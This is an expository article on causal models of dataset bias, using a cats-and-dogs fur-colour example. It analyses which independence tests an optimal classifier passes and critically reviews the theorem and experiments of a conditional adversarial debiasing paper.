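# Causal models of dataset bias: how a meaningless feature becomes correlated with the label, and when the best classifier ignores it

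## Causal graphs, biased training data and what "optimal" means

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the examples a machine-learning program learns from and the cases it is later used on. Much of the research on it concerns classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "dog" to an input such as a photograph. A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of inputs that people have already labelled, and it picks up whatever in the inputs correlates with the labels. Some of these correlations are ones its makers had in mind, but others are accidents of how somebody gathered the data, and a classifier that relies on an accident can score well on the training set and fail elsewhere. Causal models, which specify what causes what and therefore which correlations follow, explain how such accidents arise. They also make it possible to prove whether the best possible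 classifier would use the accidental feature, and which statistical test would reveal it.

*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose the dogs in the training photographs mostly have light fur and the cats mostly have dark fur. Fur colour has no bearing on whether an animal is a dog, and the classifier will be used on cats and dogs of every colour. But colour is correlated with the label in the training set, so a classifier can do well there by checking colour alone.

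Y is the label and X is the input, here the photograph. S is the signal, the part of the input that bears on the label in the task as intended, such as the shape of the muzzle and ears. B is the bias feature, fur colour, which the classifier should ignore. The classifier is f, and its output is f(X). The training data come from the training distribution, and the cases people use the classifier on come from the deployment distribution. B and Y are correlated in training and independent in deployment.

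### Reading independence off a graph

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and some independent noise, where the noise stands for everything the model leaves out. For the cats and dogs it looks like this:

```
S = noise_S
Y = g_Y(S)
B = g_B(S, noise_B)   in training;   B = noise_B   in deployment
X = g_X(S, B, noise_X)
```

The model's graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect: S → Y, S → X, B → X and, in training only, S → B. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that the assumptions are in the arrows left out. An arrow allows for an influence, which may be weak, while a missing arrow means there is none. The graph has no arrow from B to Y, which is the formal version of "fur colour doesn't matter". Changing one line of the model also leaves the others as they were. Training and deployment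 share the lines for S, Y and X and differ only in the line for B.

An intervention replaces one line with a constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as breaking the arrows that point into the variable. Observing a variable and intervening on it can give very different answers. If half the training animals are dogs and 90% of all the animals have the fur that goes with their label, then only 10% of the dark-furred animals are dogs. If we dyed every animal dark, 50% of the dark-furred animals would be dogs, because dyeing an animal doesn't change its label. A counterfactual applies the same operation to one individual with its noise held fixed, such as asking what this photograph would have looked like if this dog had been dark. The usual notation is X(b), the input that would have arisen with B set to b.

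The graph also shows which variables must be independent, which makes proofs possible. To condition on a variable is to look only at cases that share its value. In a chain, A → M → C, A and C are generally correlated, but conditioning on M removes the correlation. The same is true of a common cause, A ← M → C. For example, species makes the label and the fur colour correlated in the training set, but this correlation disappears among animals of one species. With a common effect, A → M ← C, A and C start out independent, but conditioning on M can make them dependent. Pearl's example is a pair of fair coins tossed independently. Once somebody reports that at least one came up tails, learning that one is heads tells you that the other is tails.

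Longer paths combine these patterns. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) states that conditioning on the middle of a chain or on a common cause blocks a path, and that conditioning on a common effect, or on anything downstream of it, opens a path that was blocked. If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, it "d-separates" them, and they are independent given that set.

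In the training graph, two paths connect B and Y: B ← S → Y and B → X ← S → Y. Without conditioning, the path through the photograph X is closed because X is a common effect of B and S, but B ← S → Y is open because S is a common cause, so fur colour and label are correlated. Conditioning on S blocks both paths because S is a common cause on each, so among animals with the same signal, fur colour gives no information about the label. In deployment, the arrow from S to B is gone and the only remaining path is the closed one through X, so B and Y are independent.

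However, a classifier always conditions on the photograph, X, which opens the path through it even in deployment, so fur colour may still help there. For example, a dark patch beside the head could be an ear or a shadow, and knowing the coat is dark might help to decide which. An open path allows dependence but doesn't guarantee it. Colour doesn't help if the photograph already shows the signal perfectly.

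### How the bias feature becomes tied to the label

Reimers and colleagues defend the arrow from S to B as a description of how people collect data, not a claim that being a dog lightens an animal's fur. Collectors choose photographs because they show cats or dogs, and accept an uneven mix of fur colours to get them. They would not distort the ratio of cats to dogs to correct the mix of colours. The more practical examples have the same structure. A driver-assistance system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning needs pictures of flooded roads. These are too dangerous to collect in ordinary traffic, so they come from a special facility, and the background becomes correlated with the label. Dermatologists sometimes draw a scale next to a skin lesion when they suspect it is malignant, so the scale predicts malignancy.

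They also give a case that their graph does not fit. In a system that predicts absence from work, sex may affect the label itself through pregnancy, which would make B a cause of Y. One might still want the classifier to disregard sex, but that is a decision about fairness.

B and Y can also become correlated through confounding, when an unobserved common cause affects both. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine product reviews whose readers vote on how helpful they are. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book reviews also get more helpful votes, then a cheerful tone will predict helpfulness without causing it. The hospital where an image is taken can also be a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a 2018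 study of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays at three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. The token's position varied by hospital, so it indicated how common the disease was there.

Selection produces a correlation when entry into the dataset depends on both variables. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a set of films with at least 100 reviews each. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then genre will predict the score among the films in the set. This has the same structure as the coin report, with inclusion in the dataset as the common effect. The cats and dogs example can be modelled this way too. If we start with equal numbers of light dogs, dark dogs, light cats and dark cats, then keep every light dog and dark cat and one in nine of the rest, fur colour will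 agree with the label in 90% of the animals kept, compared with half of the original population.

The fourth route is labelling that depends on B. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) distinguishes a patient's real condition from the recorded label. In one of its examples, a language model extracts disease labels from radiology reports, and the quality of the labels varies with the language of the report. The pet photographs would have the same problem if an annotator labelled every doubtful dark animal "cat". Unlike a lopsided collection of correctly labelled pictures, this dataset would contain wrong labels, and a better balance of colours would not correct them.

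The direction of the arrow between input and label also matters. Prediction runs in the causal direction when the input causes the label, as when readers vote on a review after reading it. It runs in the anti-causal direction when the label causes the input, as when a disease shapes a scan or a critic's opinion of a film shapes the review. The cats-and-dogs graph fits neither case exactly, since S causes both the label and the picture. In language, the direction can be a matter of choice. Eisenstein (2022) observes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that a writer may have had the label in mind when composing the text, whereas an annotator reads the text to decide on the label.

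Some associations between B and Y are partly causal. In Veitch and colleagues' account, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful, so tone affects the label through the text. They call the association *purely spurious* when it comes only from confounding or selection. Formally, Y is then independent of X given B and the part of X that B does not affect. Once B is known, that part contains all the information X can add about the label.

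### Optimal for which distribution?

The optimal classifier is the one with the lowest expected error. Expected error is an average over a distribution, so "optimal" has a definite meaning only when we specify the distribution.

Suppose half the animals are dogs, and the photographs are poor enough that the shape of the animal can be read correctly only 80% of the time. Fur colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in deployment. Given the label, errors in reading the shape are independent of fur colour. Multiplying out gives the share of animals in each of the four possible situations:

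| Shape as read | Label that fur colour suggests | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 72% | 40% |
| wrong | right | 18% | 10% |
| right | wrong | 8% | 40% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 10% |

The classifier only has to choose between the two cues when they conflict. Conflicts where fur is right make up 18% of all training cases, and conflicts where shape is right make up 8%, so the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of fur. The training-optimal classifier therefore always follows fur, which gives it 90% accuracy in training and 50% in deployment. A classifier that follows shape alone scores 80% in both. In deployment, the odds in a conflict are 4 to 1 in favour of shape, so following shape is optimal there.

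The learning works as intended here. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises a classifier's average error on the training data. With unlimited data from this training distribution, it would favour a classifier that relies on fur. Jones and Glocker similarly observe that dataset bias in medical imaging would show up even in a model with no error on its biased data.

The result depends on the numbers. If shape is right with probability a and fur with probability b, then when they conflict, the odds that fur is right are b(1 − a) to a(1 − b), which favour fur exactly when b is larger than a. If sharper photographs made shape right 95% of the time, the shape rule would be optimal in training too. A classifier that reports probabilities would still use fur colour. In the original example, it should be about 97% confident when the cues agree and 69% when they conflict. Fur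 colour becomes completely redundant only if shape is read perfectly.

Many researchers study that perfect case. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) treats as canonical the setting where the signal fully determines the label in the training set and the bias feature predicts it only imperfectly. A network that relies on the bias feature in that setting falls short of the training optimum, whereas in the 80/90 example such a network reaches it. The two failures need different explanations, even though the networks can behave alike.

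The agreement rate in deployment need not be 50%, either. The fur rule's accuracy equals that rate, so the fur rule beats the shape rule when colour agrees with the label more than 80% of the time and scores zero if the pattern reverses completely. Jones and Glocker conclude that no model can perform perfectly across all possible deployment settings, and that any method for reducing bias has to assume something about the causes behind the data. The training set alone is not enough to determine which assumption is right.

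### Four tests of whether a classifier uses the bias feature

The goal is accuracy in deployment, but deployment data are often unavailable during training. Researchers therefore look for properties of the classifier that would show whether it uses B. They commonly check four, and the fur rule fails all of them in training. The shape rule, which doesn't use fur, is more instructive.

Marginal independence, f(X) ⟂ B, requires the output to be statistically independent of the bias feature. Fairness research calls this demographic parity. The shape rule fails this test in the training set, where 90% of light-furred animals are dogs. It labels 74% of light-furred animals as dogs (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), compared with 26% of dark-furred ones. Its output is correlated with fur colour because the label is. Any rule that uses only shape and fur colour and passes the test in training is at most 57%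 accurate there. To exceed 50%, it has to use fur colour to equalise the rates at which it predicts "dog" for light-furred and dark-furred animals.

Conditional independence given the label, f(X) ⟂ B | Y, means that f(X) is independent of B among examples that share a label. Fairness researchers call this separation or equalized odds. The shape rule satisfies this condition because it classifies 80% of light dogs and 80% of dark dogs as "dog", and the same holds for cats. Reimers and colleagues prove a related result for the best classifier on their own graph.

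Counterfactual invariance applies to individual cases. Veitch and colleagues define it as f(X(b)) = f(X(b′)) for all values b and b′, with exceptions of probability zero. If a dog were dyed and nothing else changed, the classifier's answer would stay the same. The shape rule meets this requirement as long as dye does not affect how well the shape can be read. This criterion is the closest to the everyday meaning of "does not use fur colour", but also the hardest to check, because nobody has a photograph of the same dog in the other colour.

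Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, define risk invariance over the family of distributions obtained by changing how B depends on Y while keeping everything else fixed, including the share of each label. A classifier is risk-invariant if its expected error is the same across the family. The shape rule is risk-invariant because its accuracy is 80% on every distribution. The family includes a distribution in which B and Y are independent. On their causal graph, the optimal classifier for that distribution uses only the signal and is also the best risk-invariant classifier.

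Over this family, risk invariance is equivalent to conditional independence given the label if the classifier outputs only a label, the score counts errors, and every combination of fur and label occurs. The overall error is a weighted average of four error rates, one for each combination, and changing the association between fur and label shifts the weights. The average stays the same under every such shift only if, within each label, both colours have the same error rate.

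Counterfactual invariance is stricter. A classifier might judge light-furred animals by their ears and dark-furred animals by their tails, and be right 80% of the time either way. It would pass the conditional test and be risk-invariant, yet dyeing a particular dog's fur could well change its answer. Veitch and colleagues show that a counterfactually invariant classifier must satisfy the independence condition that matches the causal graph, but that satisfying this condition does not guarantee counterfactual invariance. They regard this gap as a basic limit of observational data.

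### What counts as "spurious"

So far we have stipulated which feature the classifier should ignore. The literature has several names for such a feature (spurious, shortcut, non-core) but no agreed definition.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang point out that such a correlation can still be reliable. The phase of the moon affects both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so brightness would be a fairly good predictor of the tides even though neither causes the other. They find that machine-learning researchers seldom use the causal sense. Very few of the 65 papers in the first round of their survey used a formal causal definition. In most, researchers judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, held up on new data, matched what a person would use, or did social harm.

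Eisenstein compares two definitions of "spurious" that are more exact. Under the first, a feature is spurious if it carries information about the label on its own. The second adds the condition that changing the feature would not change the label. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a good review if reviewers happen to like pizza, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. A word can also be relevant without being correlated with the label, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label does depend on some features commonly called spurious, such as negation words. Eisenstein concludes that no definition will work without knowledge of the subject matter.

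Definitions that compare training with deployment also disagree. In *Large Learning Rates*, a feature is spurious if its distribution given the label changes between the two while that of the core features stays the same. Fur colour qualifies, since its agreement with the label falls from 90% to 50%. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) instead require a spurious feature to add information about the label beyond what the core feature supplies in training, and to add none in deployment. Fur colour meets this condition too, as long as the shape is hard to read. If the photographs are perfectly clear, colour adds no information beyond shape even in training. It is then no longer spurious by this definition, although its correlation with the label is as strong as before and a network might still rely on it.

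Other papers place the fault in the classifier rather than the data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon et al., 2023) introduces a dataset of generated pictures of four dog breeds against various backgrounds. It calls a correlated, non-causal feature spurious only if the classifier treats it as part of the class, and harmful only if it can trigger the prediction when no dog of that breed is in the picture.

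Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) measure this in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. They take pairs of examples that differ in one feature and match in another, and check how much more often the classifier's outputs agree than the true labels do. Fur is a shortcut relative to species if this excess agreement is lower for pairs that differ in fur than for pairs that differ in species, and half the difference is the "shortcut bias". The fur rule scores 1, the maximum, and a classifier that always recognises the species scores 0. But the measure counts ordinary error as well as reliance on fur colour, so the 80% shape rule scores 0.32 even though it doesn't use fur. Its random misreadings sometimes give two animals of the same species different labels, or two animals of different species the same label.

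## Fur colour in pictures of cats and dogs: a proof that the best classifier fails one independence test and passes another

Adversarial debiasing is a common way to stop a classifier from using a feature such as fur colour when the colour of every training animal has been recorded. It adds a penalty to ordinary training. In most versions, a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict B from R, the representation computed by one of the classifier's inner layers, and the classifier is adjusted to make those predictions worse. If a very capable adversary does no better than guessing, R is independent of B.

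*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021), the published version of the paper behind the cats-and-dogs model, argues that plain independence is the wrong goal because it often lowers accuracy even on unbiased test data. In one study it cites, an age classifier trained on data biased by gender became less biased, but its accuracy on an unbiased test set fell from 78.9% to 78.1%. The paper proposes penalising dependence given the label instead, which makes the goal R ⟂ B | Y, and offers a theorem in support.

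### The label as a common cause

Their reason for conditioning on the label comes from an earlier paper by three of them. In *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Reimers, Runge and Denzler looked for a way to tell whether a trained network uses a given feature. Their toy example has images of a box or a cross with random noise in every pixel. Seven patterns of six pixels each occur in every box and in no cross, so any one of them is enough to tell the two shapes apart. They trained a network with a single six-pixel filter, which could detect only one pattern, and looked at the filter to see which one.

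All seven patterns correlated almost perfectly with the network's output (the squared correlation was at least 0.978). The label explains this, because a box contains all seven patterns and also causes the network to output "box". By Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. Conditioning on the label removes it as a possible common cause and leaves only the pixel noise. The test then checks whether, among boxes, a slightly fainter corner goes with a slightly lower output. It found this dependence for the pattern in the filter but not for the other six, which had p-values of 0.38 or more.

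Such a test can miss a dependence when data are scarce. The same paper concludes from 120 photographs that a classifier of two sparrow species uses neither the yellow patches near the eyes nor the white throat, which are the main differences between the birds. The conclusion may be right, but 120 photographs can't rule out a modest effect.

The argument also requires the label to be the only common cause of the feature and of whatever the network reads. In the cats-and-dogs graph, the common cause is instead the signal S, which also causes the label.

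### Theorem 1, line by line

According to Theorem 1, the optimal classifier on the cats-and-dogs graph satisfies conditional independence given the label and violates marginal independence. Reimers and colleagues prove it for the linear case, where every variable is a single number and every arrow is a multiplication:

```
B    = a·S + N      (N is noise, independent of S)
Y    = z·S
X    = a mixture of S and B from which S can be recovered
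f(X) = z·S
```

S could be a score for how dog-like the animal's shape is. The number a measures how strongly data collection tied fur colour to that score, and it is zero in deployment. The third line assumes that the photograph shows the signal perfectly. Under that assumption, the best classifier recovers S and multiplies it by z, which gives the right label every time.

The theorem's first half follows from one covariance:

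```
Cov(f, B) = Cov(z·S, a·S + N) = z·a·Var(S)
```

This is zero only if the signal never varies, the label doesn't depend on it, or the dataset is unbiased. Otherwise the best classifier's output is correlated with fur colour, so the classifier fails the marginal test.

For the second half, they use the partial covariance given Y. To compute it, subtract from f and from B whatever a straight-line prediction from Y can account for, then take the covariance of the remainders. The general formula is the first line below, and the second fills in the model:

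```
Cov(f, B | Y) = Cov(f, B) − Cov(f, Y)·Cov(B, Y) / Var(Y)
              = z·a·Var(S) − z²·Var(S) · z·a·Var(S) / (z²·Var(S))
              = 0
```

Reimers and colleagues conclude that penalizing plain dependence pushes training away from the best classifier. The dataset fixes a, so they expect training to lower z·a·Var(S) by lowering z, which makes the output depend less on the signal.

Another way to satisfy the penalty is arguably worse. Suppose z, a and the variances of S and N are all 1. The output S − B/2 is then uncorrelated with B, and it has the smallest squared error in training of any linear output with that property. It removes the correlation by giving fur colour a negative weight. In deployment, colour carries no information about the signal, so subtracting B/2 only adds error.

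This happens in practice. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained a small model on a protected variable and a noisy measurement that the protected variable influences. Ordinary training gave both inputs a weight of about 0.7. With an adversary enforcing plain independence, the measurement's weight was about 0.6 and the protected variable's about −0.6. This made the output independent of the protected variable, as intended, but the model still used that variable by subtracting it.

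The conditional half of the theorem has a much shorter proof. In this model, Y = z·S and f(X) = z·S, so the classifier's output equals the label. Once the label is fixed, the output is a constant, and a constant is independent of every variable. Reimers and colleagues suggest extending their proof to nonlinear processes using a kernel space, which turns curved relationships into straight ones. The short proof already covers those processes because it does not use linearity.

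This proof doesn't use the causal graph either, so a pass means little here. A perfect classifier would pass the same test for muzzle shape, even though it relies on that shape. It would also pass when predicting absence from work, a case that Reimers and colleagues exclude from their model, where sex affects the label through pregnancy. If a program predicted every absence correctly, its output would be independent of sex given the label, however much it relied on sex.

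### Adding noise to the labels

Real labels are seldom an exact function of what a picture shows. Let Y = z·S + E, where E is noise with variance v, independent of S and B. The classifier with the smallest expected squared error still outputs z·S, because nothing in the photograph predicts E. It ignores fur colour completely. Its covariances with B and with Y are the same as before, and so is the covariance of B with Y. Only the variance of the label changes, to z²·Var(S) + v:

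```
Cov(f, B | Y) = z·a·Var(S) − z²·Var(S) · z·a·Var(S) / (z²·Var(S) + v)
              = z·a·Var(S) · v / (z²·Var(S) + v)
```

For a biased dataset, the partial covariance is zero only when v is zero. When z, a and the variances of S and N all equal 1 and v = 0.25, it is 0.2, which corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.41. Any reasonable test on a few hundred pictures would detect this. As v grows, the label becomes useless as a stand-in for the signal, and the partial covariance approaches z·a·Var(S), the value for the marginal test.

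This is because the path B ← S → X → f(X) in the graph connects fur colour to the output. Conditioning on S would block the path, but conditioning on Y blocks it only if Y reveals S exactly.

The effect is just as strong with two categories. Suppose the photographs are clear, fur colour agrees with the true species 90% of the time, and annotators mislabel 10% of the animals at random. A classifier that always identifies the true species without using fur colour will classify 99% of the light-furred animals labelled "dog" as dogs. It will classify only 50% of the dark-furred animals labelled "dog" as dogs, because the other half are mislabelled cats.

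This problem probably affects one of the examples in the preprint by Reimers and colleagues, in which dermatologists draw a scale beside a suspicious lesion. Suppose the label comes from a biopsy, and the lesion's appearance predicts the result only roughly. Among the benign lesions, those with a scale are the ones that looked worrying. A classifier that judges by the lesion alone will rate them as more dangerous than the other benign ones, and so fail the conditional test. A penalty based on that test would push the classifier to give less weight to real warning signs.

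Whether a classifier that uses shape alone passes the conditional test depends on where the noise enters. If the label is exact and only the photograph is unclear, it passes, as the 80% shape rule did. In their work on reviews, Veitch and colleagues give the general rule for which test fits which causal graph.

### When the training optimum ignores fur anyway

Since S separates Y from B in the cats-and-dogs graph, P(Y | X) = P(Y | S) whenever S can be computed from the photograph X. Even if the labels are noisy, the best classifier in training therefore uses S alone, and it is also the best in deployment because Y is generated from S in the same way in both.

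Under the theorem's assumptions, ordinary training on unlimited data would find a classifier that ignores fur colour, even without a penalty. The theorem shows that a conditional penalty does not harm the best classifier when labels are exact, but not why anyone would need one.

A network might rely on colour for several reasons. Real training sets are finite, and the network may settle on colour because it is easier to learn. There may also be more than one best classifier. If N is zero, fur colour determines the signal, and a rule based on colour does exactly as well in training as a rule based on shape. Often the signal can't be fully recovered, and then colour improves the guess.

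*Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation* (Hwa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a synthetic example in which the signal doesn't fully determine the label. Each image has four blurred spots. The two on one diagonal share one value, the signal, and the two on the other diagonal share another, the bias feature. Both values lie between 1 and 4 for one label and between 3 and 7 for the other, and they vary independently within each label. A signal between 3 and 4 is therefore consistent with either label, and the bias feature helps to determine which is correct.

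Hwa and colleagues give the highest possible accuracy as 94% with both values and 83% with the signal alone. (Those figures fit a second range of 3 to 6. For 3 to 7 they would be about 97% and 87.5%.) An ordinary network reached 94%. It reached 87% with a conditional penalty on the output and 84% with a conditional penalty on the inner representation. The penalty lowers accuracy here on data with the training correlation, as it should, because part of the ordinary network's accuracy came from the bias feature. The claim by Reimers and colleagues that conditional penalties reduce bias without lowering accuracy depends on the signal being fully visible.

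### From a test to a training penalty

An independence test gives a yes or a no, but training requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the network's weights and can be computed from a mini-batch, the small group of pictures that the network processes at one step. Reimers and colleagues try three such quantities. In each case, they multiply the quantity by an adjustable factor and add it to the usual classification loss.

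Conditional mutual information measures how much R tells about B once the label is known:

```
MI(R; B | Y) = Σ p(r,b,y) · log [ p(y)·p(r,b,y) / ( p(r,y)·p(b,y) ) ]
```

If R and B are independent given Y, the fraction inside the logarithm equals 1 everywhere, so the sum is zero. The probabilities are unknown, so Reimers and colleagues estimate them again in every mini-batch by placing a small bell curve on each data point.

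The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares two tables of similarities between pairs of pictures, one for the bias feature and one for the network's outputs. HSIC is above zero if pairs with similar fur colour tend to get similar outputs. The conditional version multiplies these tables by another matrix that reduces the part of the similarity that the label explains.

The printed formula reduces the label's contribution but doesn't remove it. With two equally common labels and a narrow bell curve, the matrix scales that contribution by 2/3, and the formula applies the matrix twice, so an ideal classifier whose output equals the label would still incur 4/9 of the unconditional penalty. This version lies between the two criteria, and the best classifier doesn't bring it to zero, although the theorem would suggest that it does.

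The last penalty extends a method from *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which trains an adversary to predict B from R and penalises the correlation between its prediction and the true value of B. That correlation can be zero even when R and B are dependent, so Reimers and colleagues use two small networks to search for a function of R and a function of B that correlate as strongly as possible. This maximum correlation is zero only if R and B are independent. To condition on the label, they replace the correlation with a partial correlation.

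All of these can act on the network's final output or on an inner layer. An inner layer can be dependent on fur colour among dogs even if the final answer is "dog" for all of them. This happens if the layer distinguishes breeds and light fur is more common in the training pictures of some breeds than of others. Hwa and colleagues prefer to penalise the inner layer, because the rest of the network can otherwise stay biased. Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2025), in *DISCO*, penalise only the final prediction, so the inner layers can still use the bias feature where it helps to extract the signal. This is their answer to the objection that conditional independence is too strict a requirement. On synthetic images, Reimers and colleagues also apply their own penalties to the final output.

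They acknowledge that somebody has to know the bias feature and give it a numerical value for every training image, and that estimates of conditional dependence are less stable than those of plain dependence when data are limited.

### Green crosses and violet squares

The synthetic experiment uses 8×8-pixel images that show either a cross or a square. In the 600 training images, every cross is green and every square is violet. In the test set, shape and colour are independent. A classifier that used only the intended feature would score 100% there, and one that used only the other feature would score 50%.

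Reimers and colleagues ran the experiment once with shape as the label and once with colour, in case networks prefer one of the two. They trained each method from 100 random starting points on the same data. The averages below have standard errors of between 1 and 2.1 percentage points, which indicate how much the averages might change with a different set of starting points.

| Penalty | Test accuracy, shape is the label | Test accuracy, colour is the label |
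|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| Mutual information, unconditional | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Mutual information, conditional | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| HSIC, unconditional | 74.4% | 59.0% |
| HSIC, conditional | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| Maximum correlation, unconditional | 75.7% | 80.7% |
| Maximum correlation, conditional | 85.4% | 86.7% |

Every conditional penalty did better than its unconditional counterpart. Reimers and colleagues also reimplemented four earlier methods. With shape as the label, these scored between 73.6% and 77.1%, all below the network with no penalty. With colour as the label, one of the four scored 83.7%, higher than the network with no penalty.

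The gains over no penalty are less impressive. With shape as the label, they are 2.1 to 3.5 points, which is between one and two standard errors of the difference, so they could be due to chance. With colour as the label, they are close to 8 points, or about four standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

One of the four earlier methods also complicates the comparison, because it already uses a conditional penalty, although Reimers and colleagues count it among the unconditional ones. In this method, Zhang and colleagues give an adversary the true label along with the classifier's output. They prove that if the adversary gains nothing from the output, the output is independent of B given the label. The method scored 74.7% and 75.0% in the two experiments, while the same adversary without the label scored 73.6% and 83.7%. Conditioning on the label therefore made almost no difference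 in one experiment and lowered the score by nearly 9 points in the other.

A related problem is that the ablation, which is meant to change one ingredient of a method at a time, also changed the training settings when shape was the label. According to the preprint's appendix, the two correlation penalties that do not condition on the label ran for 1,000 passes through the data with a penalty weight of 1. The two that do ran for 30 passes with a weight of 0.0625 and a learning rate ten times lower. The gain of 9 or 10 points that Reimers and colleagues attribute to conditioning could come partly from these differences. The experiment with colour as the label is a cleaner comparison because each penalty in the table has the same settings as its conditional counterpart. The conditional versions lead there by 3.8, 27.8 and 6.0 points.

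### What can the penalty act on?

It is also unclear why a conditional penalty should help at all on this dataset. In the experiment with shape as the label, the rule "green means cross" labels every training image correctly. It gives all crosses one output and all squares another, so on the training set its output is independent of colour given the label. The same is true of the rule that uses shape. Both rules therefore have zero classification error and zero penalty under an ideal conditional penalty.

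Kavak and colleagues state the general requirement that every value of the bias feature must occur, however rarely, with every label. If the label determines the bias feature, they write, no method can generally remove the bias without further guidance. Reweighting the data, another common repair, has the same limit, since it can't add a violet cross to a set that has none. The aquaplaning example may have this problem too. If every picture of a flooded road comes from the test facility and every safe picture from ordinary traffic, there is no way to tell from the training set whether the water or the background matters. Adding some pictures of the dry facility would help more than any penalty.

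The colour of a cross varies slightly in the synthetic images. Reimers and colleagues set the hue to 0.3 for green and 0.9 for violet, then add noise of up to 0.1 in either direction to every pixel. The bias feature is the average colour of the image after the noise is added. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the average hue within one label has a standard deviation of about 0.007, compared with a gap of 0.6 between the labels. A conditional penalty can discourage an output that changes gradually with these small differences in hue, but it has no effect on one that switches sharply between green and violet. The penalty may push some networks towards using shape early in training, when their outputs still change gradually with hue, but none of the experiments tests this.

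Reimers and colleagues also used information about the right feature when they chose the settings for their own penalties. They trained ten networks for each combination of settings and compared them on an unbiased validation set, which does contain violet crosses. They note that these settings influence whether a network uses colour or shape. For the competing methods, they used the values from the original papers where these existed, because a free search could have switched the penalty off by setting its weight to zero. Although this precaution was sensible, it meant that they could tune their own penalties down to a small weight but not most of the others.

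The preprint's appendix reports three statistical tests of whether the trained networks met the conditional criterion. With shape as the label, none of the 300 networks trained with the new penalties passed any of the tests. With colour as the label, at least 99 of the 100 networks trained without a penalty passed each test, so there was no detectable dependence for a penalty to remove. The penalties still raised accuracy by about 8 points in that case.

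These results are hard to reconcile with the theorem's explanation. If the penalties worked by making the output conditionally independent of the bias feature, the networks that improved should pass the test more often than the others. The unpenalised networks in the colour experiment are also puzzling, because they misclassify a fifth of the test images but show no sign of using shape. Either the tests failed to detect a dependence or the errors had another cause.

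### Real cats and dogs

Reimers and colleagues also used real photographs of cats and dogs, labelled by whether the animal's fur is dark or light. They set aside a fifth of each combination of species and colour as an unbiased test set and built eleven training sets from the rest. In the first training set, all the dogs are light and all the cats are dark. The shares of dark dogs and light cats then rise by ten percentage points with each set, until all the dogs are dark and all the cats are light. The sixth set is balanced.

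All eleven sets are the same size, which the rarest combination limits to 2,469 pictures. The researchers trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier of moderate size, from scratch. Starting from a network already trained on the ImageNet collection is the usual practice, but it would have brought in thousands of other dog pictures. Each result is an average of three runs.

| Dark-furred share of dogs | No penalty | HSIC, unconditional | HSIC, conditional | Gain of conditional over none (points) |
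|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% | −1.2 |
| 10% | 80.0% | 75.9% | 80.1% | +0.1 |
| 20% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 85.5% | +1.0 |
| 30% | 85.2% | 83.4% | 86.3% | +1.1 |
| 40% | 85.9% | 86.1% | 87.5% | +1.6 |
| 50% | 85.9% | 86.3% | 86.0% | +0.1 |
| 60% | 86.6% | 84.4% | 85.6% | −1.0 |
| 70% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.9% | +1.5 |
| 80% | 82.9% | 82.0% | 83.6% | +0.7 |
| 90% | 77.3% | 75.7% | 79.1% | +1.8 |
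| 100% | 61.2% | 60.6% | 61.6% | +0.4 |

The conditional penalty beat the unconditional one on all eight partly biased sets, by 2.6 points on average. About two thirds of that gap arose because the network did worse with the unconditional penalty than with no penalty. This fits the first half of the theorem well, because it shows that penalising unconditional dependence damages a classifier trained on biased data.

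The conditional penalty gained an average of 0.9 points over ordinary training in those eight sets. Reimers and colleagues report that in six of the seven sets where their method came first, the unpenalised result lay outside their method's 95% confidence interval. With only three runs, though, that interval should extend about 4.3 standard errors in each direction, rather than the 2 that is usual for large samples. The unpenalised result lies outside this wider interval in about four of the six sets.

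The network already did rather well without the penalty. When 10% of the training dogs are dark, fur colour agrees with the label for 90% of the training animals, and a rule based on colour would score 50% on the test set. The unpenalised network scored 80.0%, less than 6 points below its result on balanced data. The conditional penalty recovered 0.1 points of that gap. With 90% dark dogs, it recovered 1.8 points of an 8.6-point gap.

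At 0% and 100%, fur colour and label coincide exactly, and accuracy was close to 61% with or without a penalty. Fur colour has only two values here and doesn't vary at all within a label, whereas the synthetic images had faint variation. The penalty gave no clear gain, as expected from Kavak and colleagues' requirement.

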